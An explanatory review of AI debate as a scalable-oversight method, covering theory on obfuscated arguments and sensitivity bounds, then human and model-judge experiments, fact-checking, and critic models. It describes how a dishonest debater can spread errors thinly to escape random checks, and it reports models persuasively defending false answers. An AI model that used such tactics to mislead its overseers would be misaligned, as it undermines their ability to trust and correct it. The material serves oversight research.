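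If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false one. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the assumption, as few as one of her claims might be false, and his chance might be only one in 50.

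Li and colleagues extend this idea to any rule for combining sub-claims. They call a set of sub-claims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the verdict. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i by solving a linear program, which here means finding the smallest total that meets some simple conditions:

minimize t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

where no weight is negative and the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1.

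The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, every sensitive set contains at least 17 of the 66. Bob can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 papers no weight, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If all 99 sub-claims must be true, each one is a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 99.

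The same number comes out of a second linear program, called the dual, which gives weights to the sensitive sets instead:

maximize the sum of w_B over all sensitive sets B

where no weight is negative and, for each sub-claim, the weights of the sets that contain it add up to at most 1.

This program finds how thinly a liar can spread errors. If the liar reverses the answers in one sensitive set, chosen at random in proportion to these weights, the verdict is always wrong, but each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. This is why ρ here equals the ρ in the definition of stability.

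### The protocol and its proof

The rules set a limit ρ and a number of rounds d.

1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Under the agreed rule, the answers must lead to her claim.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity at those answers. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to his weights, and the debate continues with it.
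4. After d rounds, a person answers the one remaining question. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every sub-claim and keep the sensitivity of each step within the limit.

Now suppose that her claim is false. Some of her answers to the sub-claims must be false, because the agreed rule gives the right verdict when all of them are correct. Correcting the false answers would reverse the verdict, so together they form a sensitive set, and Bob's weights on them add up to at least 1. His weights add up to at most ρ in all, so he picks a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in the next round, and after d rounds

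P(Alice loses) ≥ ρ^(−d)

The table gives the resources needed for a three-round debate if each round is like the one described. The limits are rounded up to whole numbers.

| What Alice says about the 99 sub-claims | Limit ρ she needs | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| 90 are true, and the majority decides | 3 | 27 |
| 66 are true, and the majority decides | 4 | 64 |
| 55 are true, and the majority decides | 10 | 1,000 |
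| 50 are true, and the majority decides | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all have to be | 99 | 970,299 |

With a limit of 4, a dishonest Alice loses at least one debate in 64 on average, so the judge has to repeat the debate and reject the claim if Alice ever loses. 191 debates are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time, and a person answers one question in each. With a limit of 99, the same reliability takes about 2.9 million debates, which is three times the work of checking all 970,299 final questions.

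These figures assume that people never make mistakes about the final question. If people wrongly reject a true answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. The judge would then have to go by how often Alice loses, and a liar who loses 1.6% of her debates is hard to tell from an honest debater who loses 1%.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

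In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does. The guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees the opponent's choice can always win, but no single choice beats all three. Similarly, there is a good Bob for each Alice, but he may do badly against a different Alice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

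A dominant strategy is one that works for a player whatever the opponent does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob's random choice works against every Alice, even one much more capable than him. Telling the truth also works for Alice against every Bob, if she has an argument within the limit. Li and colleagues expect these dominant strategies to make training more stable. Their guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest prover's reward only on average over many questions.

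Bob now only solves a linear program and makes a random choice, however. A computer program could do this without any knowledge of the subject, because it doesn't require looking for mistakes or judging whether a sub-claim is plausible. With many sub-claims, this can still be hard because there may be an enormous number of sensitive sets, although the solution is obvious for a majority vote. The result makes precise the conclusion Barnes and Christiano reached in 2020, that when nobody can locate the flaw, the judge can rely on an argument only as far as random checks would expose a false one. ρ^d gives roughly the number of checks needed.

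### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no other protocol can succeed with far fewer questions. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker. It sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can question Alice without limit, but it can put only m questions to the human-judgment oracle. Those m questions include any that Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say.

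If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a liar can spread errors so thinly over the final questions that each is wrong with a probability of at most ρ^(−d), even though the main claim is always false. A checker that asks m questions then has at most an m × ρ^(−d) chance of hitting an error. Until it does, it sees exactly what it would have seen if the claim were true. A checker whose verdict is wrong with a probability of at most δ must therefore ask at least

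m ≥ (1 − 2δ) × ρ^d

questions. For an error rate of 5% and three rounds, this is 58 questions if ρ is 4 and about 873,000 if ρ is 99.

The bound assumes that the final questions are all different. If all 99 sub-claims depended on the same question, a single answer would settle them. The proof also allows any pattern of answers, but in practice answers are often related. For example, a reader who finds invented data in one paper has reason to doubt other papers by the same scientist.

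The other main assumption is that the checker can learn about human judgment only by asking. Interactive proofs such as those behind IP = PSPACE avoid this limit by using the formula that produces the answers, but nobody has a formula for a person's judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods will carry over to people, though they hope a weaker assumption about human judgment might still lead to better protocols. They also suggest using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol ignores.

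### Arguments that depend on every step

A mathematical proof fails if any step is false, however it is broken up. In the calculation with 1,024 steps, each halving gives two claims that must both be true, so ρ is only 2. But it takes ten halvings to reach a single step, so ρ^d is 2^10, which is still 1,024.

Additional proofs do not help either. Suppose Alice offers three proofs of 99 steps each, and the judge accepts the claim if at least two are correct. If the claim is false, at least two proofs are flawed, but each may have only one false step. Bob then has a 2 in 3 chance of picking a flawed proof and then a 1 in 99 chance of picking its false step, which is worse than his chance against a single proof. Extra evidence lowers the sensitivity only when a false conclusion would require a large share of the final claims to be false.

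Long contracts have the same problem if one bad clause can ruin them, and so do programs if one bug can let an attacker in. But a conclusion that rests on many studies, or on many separate pieces of evidence in a trial, may still be correct if a few of them are wrong.

Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to reject sensitive arguments when people have to judge the steps. If a conclusion depends on 99 uncertain judgments all being right, it probably deserves little trust anyway. This reasoning is weaker when each step is very reliable, as in a proof that experts have checked line by line.

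Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write mathematical sub-claims as proofs that a computer can check, for example in Lean, and to use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. The researchers call it optimistic to hope that all important problems can be divided this way. A safety review of a large program, for instance, may need every part to be sound and also depend on people's judgment about what counts as safe.

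Barnes has suggested looking instead for limits on what a dishonest debater can do. To make an obfuscated argument, the debater has to spread the chance of error over many final claims. This is easy when the claims are about ranges of possible factors of a number, because one range looks much like another. Barnes thinks it may often be difficult in other subjects, and that debaters may be able to tell when it is.

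## Does debate help a judge who lacks the facts?

To test debate, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge cannot. The simplest way to create them is to give the debaters a text and keep it from the judge. Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Since the stories are invented, judges can rarely work out the answers from general knowledge.

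### Ninety seconds with the story

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to each two-answer question. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

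The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look through the story and decide. They did the task with the story alone, with the excerpts added, and with both the excerpts and the arguments added. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, the excerpts raised their accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%. With the arguments added as well, accuracy was 71.7%, so they gave no further improvement. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

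The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also read both rounds of argument. The difference was not statistically significant.

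In both experiments the judges could see the story, so they lacked time more than facts. A judge who doubted an argument could search the story herself, so the opponent may have had little to add.

### Hiding the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave the judge no direct access to the story. They recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, who alternated between debating and judging. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

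For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies in which a single speaker, with twice the space, defended an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The researchers estimate that people who had read the story would be right about 92.5% of the time.

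Consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

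The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy version until June, and the participants changed over those months. The researchers could only partly correct for this.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the speaker. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In consultancies, where GPT-4 argued alone, judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%). It defended wrong answers so poorly that an opponent had little to expose.

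### Language models as debaters

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model then picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Each debate had three rounds, and debates and consultancies had the same total limit of 900 words. In the main test with people, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

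| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

("No help" means that the judge saw only the question and the two answers.)

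Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were, by changing the model and the number of versions of each argument it could choose from. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Extra skill helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. Consultants improved most at defending wrong answers, perhaps because developers had trained these models to be honest, which left them more room to improve at arguing for something false.

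Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because judges could have used the questions to settle whatever they were unsure of. Judges' confidence, however, did help indicate whether they were right. When the researchers discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the debated questions, and the remaining verdicts were 94% accurate.

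### What the quotations contributed

Debaters in these experiments could lie about anything except the wording of the story. Khan and colleagues used software that compared each quotation with the text and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly. They also ran debates before a model judge with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only, so free argument helped the side that was wrong. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

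The researchers reason that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had never read the real story could not tell it was made up.

But the amount of text quoted does not explain why debate did better than consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and debaters 3.5%, yet judges did worse with consultants. An opponent can show the judge unfavorable passages that the other side leaves out. This only works if the opponent finds the right passage. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, 67% of the debates that people misjudged involved a poor choice of quotations by the side with the right answer.

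Many subjects have no equivalent of an exact quotation from a complete and trusted text. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates about physics could use experimental data, but note that a model may know things from its training that no tool can easily verify.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have views about health, politics or technology before they hear any argument, which is rarely true of an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims, with some judges who held mainstream beliefs and others who were sceptical of them. Debate between two AI advisers beat consultancy by 10% overall. It improved accuracy in both groups, by 15.2% for the mainstream judges but only 4.7% for the sceptics, who had misjudged the claims at first.

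In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied prior beliefs in five experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so judges had to weigh one side's claims against the other's.

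About half the judges in each experiment started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. All the judges chose between the two statements before and after the debate or consultancy. In the debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

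The judges' accuracy rose by 16.3 points after the debate, but they started below 50%, and guessing at random would have brought them up to that level. Only 7.6 of the points lie above it. The direct comparison with consultancy is even weaker evidence for debate. People who had heard a debate were 8.9 points more accurate than people who had heard a consultant, but with roughly 100 people in each experiment, chance alone would typically shift such a difference by about 7 points.

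The final accuracy is also far below the 84% and 88% that people reached when debaters could quote a hidden story. The tasks differ too much to say how much of the gap comes from the missing quotations.

### Does the correction carry over?

Carro and colleagues also asked whether a debate changes what people believe about related questions. Suppose someone thinks supersonic airliners never existed and reads a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s. If the debate convinces her that they did exist, she should also be better at judging a statement about a commercial flight's accident in 2000.

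In this experiment, people were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% of the time on a related question afterwards. These data do not establish the paper's conclusion that the benefit transfers. After correction for the number of tests, the comparison with guessing gave a p-value of 1.0, so results like these would be unsurprising if debate had no effect on related questions.

Carro and colleagues argue for transfer partly because accuracy on related questions (58.4%) was close to accuracy on questions the debate had addressed directly (57.6%). But the uncertainty about the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so an experiment this size could have missed a large loss of accuracy on related questions. Transfer is still possible, and it would matter a great deal for oversight because nobody can hold a debate on every question.

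### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can outvote a member who makes a mistake. Carro and colleagues regrouped the verdicts from their debate experiments into panels and counted the votes. The panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

Much of this may come from voting itself. The individual judges whose verdicts went into the panels were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. If three such judges vote independently, the majority is right about 66.7% of the time. Voting makes a group more accurate than its members if they are usually right, but less accurate if they are usually wrong, as they were before these debates. Debate is therefore useful to a panel if it raises the individual judges' accuracy above 50%.

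Discussion after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, then fell to 62.2% after three to ten minutes of discussion. In groups where one person deliberated with two AI models, it rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate, then to 57.1% after discussion. The increases after the debate were not significant either.

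### AI models that already know the answer

Developers want AI models to do some of the judging because people cannot read millions of debates. Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges on the same statements.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
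| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models were right so often at the start that debate could improve their accuracy only slightly. Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether debate helps a model that lacks the facts, but it shows that reading a debate can make a small model give up correct answers.

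To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some of the models to hold a false view of the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

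Panels of models gained less than panels of people. Majority voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, given different beliefs, raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, and seven copies did no better. When the researchers made three copies discuss the debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. In three-copy panels that did not have to agree, a copy that was alone in its answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong.

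The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personalities. In mixed panels of seven, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion (p = .006). The researchers changed the models and the personalities together, so the results do not show which helped. Copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, and adding more copies does not correct a mistake they all make.

### When a few fact-checks do harm

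A small experiment in 2026 found that letting AI judges look up a few of the facts they lacked made their judgments worse.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, with three debates on each question. The debaters had a page-long description of the world, and the judge did not. Before deciding, the judge could ask another model, which had the description, whether the text supported a claim. This fact-checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or a smaller model, Llama 3 8B.

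| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest side's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for twenty fact-checks, which comes from only 39. The zero error rate there is weak evidence, because a judge who was wrong 5.3% of the time, as with five checks, would still get all 39 right about one time in eight. The increase from 1.9% to 9.4% is stronger evidence, since it means 30 wrong verdicts instead of 6 on the same debates.

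The experimenter read the debates in which a judge had been right without fact-checks and wrong with them, and found two ways that checking misled the judge. In the first, the judge checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid but not whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which weakened the honest debater's case. About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes were of this type, so the fact-checker caused part of the harm, and a better one might prevent it.

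In other debates, the judge checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. The fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge then trusted the rest of that debater's case. This accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes. A more careful fact-checker would not help, because the judge chose a bad question and drew the wrong conclusion from a correct answer. People could easily make the same mistake with a speaker who gets small details right.

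The result without any fact-checks is also odd, because the 70B judge was right 98% of the time despite knowing nothing about the worlds and being unable to verify anything. It must have inferred the answers from the debates themselves. In a sample exchange about whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy, the dishonest debater admitted that iron output had overtaken earlier bronze output and only called the fact misleading. This judge would have found it much harder to catch a debater who invented production figures, and a fact-check might then have helped more.

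### If the judge could read the story

Hiding a text from a capable reader creates an unusual kind of weak judge, because the judge could do well if it had the text. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story and 75.6% of the time after a debate without it. Debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between having no help and having the story.

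A verified quotation gives new information even to an ideal reasoner who has not seen the story. Debate could therefore succeed in all these experiments without helping a judge who has every relevant fact but cannot work out what follows from them.

The experiments are more informative about a judge who has a record that contains the facts but is too long for her to read. An opponent who points her to the relevant page helps her in the same way as one who quotes a page she cannot see. The judges in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues were in roughly this position, since they had the whole story but only 90 seconds to use it. Excerpts that pointed them to the right place helped them, but the arguments about those excerpts did not.

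Pointing to a passage may not be enough to help a judge who has already read everything. An engineer might read every line of a program, including the faulty one, and still not see the fault. An opposing debater has no hidden text to reveal to her, so he has to give her a reason she can follow, such as an input that makes the program fail. None of the experiments with hidden stories required a debater to find such a reason.

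## Does debate help a judge who has the facts but cannot work out the answer?

Researchers can test debate without hiding any information from the judge by using an AI judge that reasons less well than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a large early set of such tests at Google DeepMind for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

### Early tests with nothing hidden

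They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and offered the judge two answers to each question. Three sets relied on articles hidden from the judge, like the experiments with hidden stories. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these were text-only and covered school mathematics, general academic subjects, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and formal logic. The sixth combined text with images.

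Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. On the five text-only sets, judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy. This was an easy comparison to win, because the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. A judge who can see the whole question can also simply answer it, and debate rarely improved on that:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
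| Gemma 7B | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to follow the debates and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain from debaters no more capable than itself. If they are right, only the results for the two mid-strength judges bear on whether debate helps, and one positive result at p = 0.037 among several tests is weak evidence that it does.

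The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. Twelve came from the logic set, where the judge gets statements such as "Fae is a cat" and has to say which of two chains of reasoning is correct. In 11 of the 12, the judge itself made the logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The theorems about debate assume that a judge can reliably check one small step, but this judge sometimes failed to.

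Other tests let the speaker choose which answer to defend. On the text-only sets, the model chose the right one 84% of the time. When the model argued alone, a setup called open consultancy, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent replied, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, commented on the Alignment Forum version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this did not surprise him. He sees the procedure as a way to extract what a model believes, which cannot catch the model's own mistakes.

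### A proposer, a critic and a judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave the judge a different task. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the solution is right. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend a position it believes to be false. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

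The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid into the second, then apply it exactly to a new grid. Programs are checked with hidden tests, and puzzle answers are checked against a known grid. The judges were weaker at solving the problems than the debaters. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

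The paper's error rates for this pair correspond to the following verdicts:

| | Right solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 74 | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Debate | 75 | 0 | 10 | 35 |

A judge who accepted everything would be correct 62.5% of the time here, simply because most solutions are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. For each kind of solution,

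F1 = 2 × (correct verdicts on that kind) / (2 × (correct verdicts on that kind) + all mistaken verdicts)

The judge made 23 mistakes in consultancy and 10 with a critic. The critic raised its average F1 score from 0.766 to 0.906, a gain of 14.0 points. The score rose from 0.866 to 0.938 on right solutions and from 0.667 to 0.875 on wrong ones. A judge who accepted everything would score 0 on wrong solutions and only 0.385 on average.

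| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

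The last two experiments could reliably detect only gains of about 3 to 5 points, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

In the three successful pairings, judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions. Endorsements of wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. In the Gemini pair, the judge went from accepting about half of the wrong solutions to accepting fewer than a quarter. Rejections of right solutions changed by less than 3 points.

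### How much depends on the judge

The first gain in the table depends partly on the judge's instructions. The researchers originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to check the program itself. When they simplified the instructions, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and they regard the lower figure as the sounder estimate. They also repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, so that the judge was as strong as the debaters.

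| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 in consultancy | Macro-F1 in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

The debate scores barely changed. The gain from debate shrank because the judge got better without a critic, and in the last row the gain is no longer statistically significant. These figures are consistent with the older result that Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from debates between copies of itself.

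### Two conditions for a useful critique

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that separate the three successes from the two failures. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In both failed pairings, the critic was essentially no better. The debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

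The judge must also check what the critic says. One programming task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. (A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it.) The top node's subtree has n nodes and each of the others has at least one, so the total cannot be less than 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and an easy case, found no error and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and tried three nodes with a total of 3. The program built a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5, so the judge rejected the program.

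This judge had all the facts from the start. The critic pointed out a consequence that the judge had missed but could confirm in a few steps, much as a reader who has not found the factors of 8,051 can check them by multiplying once they are given.

The gpt-oss judge had a similar opportunity but did not use it. A critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was 0, but wrongly said that it printed 0. The program printed 4, and the correct output was 1. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, wrongly stating that it had a special rule for 0.

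To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether judges had checked anything themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The rate of checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for the gpt-oss judge, and from 67% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge. The three successful judges checked in at least 88% of the reviewed cases in both formats. No person has verified these labels yet, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the gpt-oss judge's 51-point drop.

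Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers call theirs a hypothesis. Both conditions held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the data cannot show whether either would be enough by itself. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers measure both conditions before relying on a critic, but this requires a set of problems with known answers, which is hardest to find in the subjects where people most need help judging.

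The experiment also gives little evidence about dishonest critics, because the critic's aim was to be right about the solution. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own. If critics were always honest, a developer could get about the same result by taking the critic's verdict directly, but the judge is needed in case a critic tries to mislead.

### One critique did the work

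The researchers also gave the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not measurably change. For the Gemini pair, the shorter version cost about 13 cents per puzzle, compared with 49 cents for a full debate. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smallest judge's score by 5.6 points.

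Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. This can be reconciled with the theory, in which many rounds narrow a long argument down to one step. Later rounds have nothing left to narrow when the critic can name the decisive fact at once, such as a failing input that refutes a program or a mismatched square that refutes a grid. In both experiments, one statement could expose the flaw, so neither tested whether rebuttals help when an argument is too long for that.

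### Critiques for human reviewers

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that single critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were also harder to criticize.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried this on code at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. They then trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs, using contractors' ratings of its critiques as the reward. For comparison, other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, reviewed the programs without help. They typically spent about fifty minutes on each program.

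CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones in 63% of cases. The researchers think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

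The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Reviewers who started from a draft by CriticGPT, often deleting some of its comments, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. But the test programs all had known bugs, so the comparison does not show how often a critique would lead a reviewer to reject a sound program.

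The later experiment with proposers and critics did include sound programs. Critics objected to a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of all programming cases, but in no more than 1.7% of the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that false objections are easier to make plausible for code than for puzzles. In one case, a critic worked through a correct program by hand, forgot a step that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its mistake. A judge who cannot run the program has to follow the whole calculation to see which is right.

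### A fair comparison between procedures

In a debate, the judge always hears the case for the right answer. A consultant assigned a side at random makes that case only half the time, so debate may do better just because it gives the judge more information. Letting the consultant choose a side biases the comparison the other way. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose on school mathematics questions and picked the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore be over 90% accurate without providing any oversight.

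They propose to measure how much better a speaker does by telling the truth. The same speaker argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p_F the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second. The Agent Score Difference is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes a truthful speaker with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, however, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the speaker is on, so they do add up to 1. These invented figures show how the measure treats different procedures:

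| Procedure | p_T | p_F | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge believes every speaker | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One speaker | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| The judge ignores the speaker and answers alone | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
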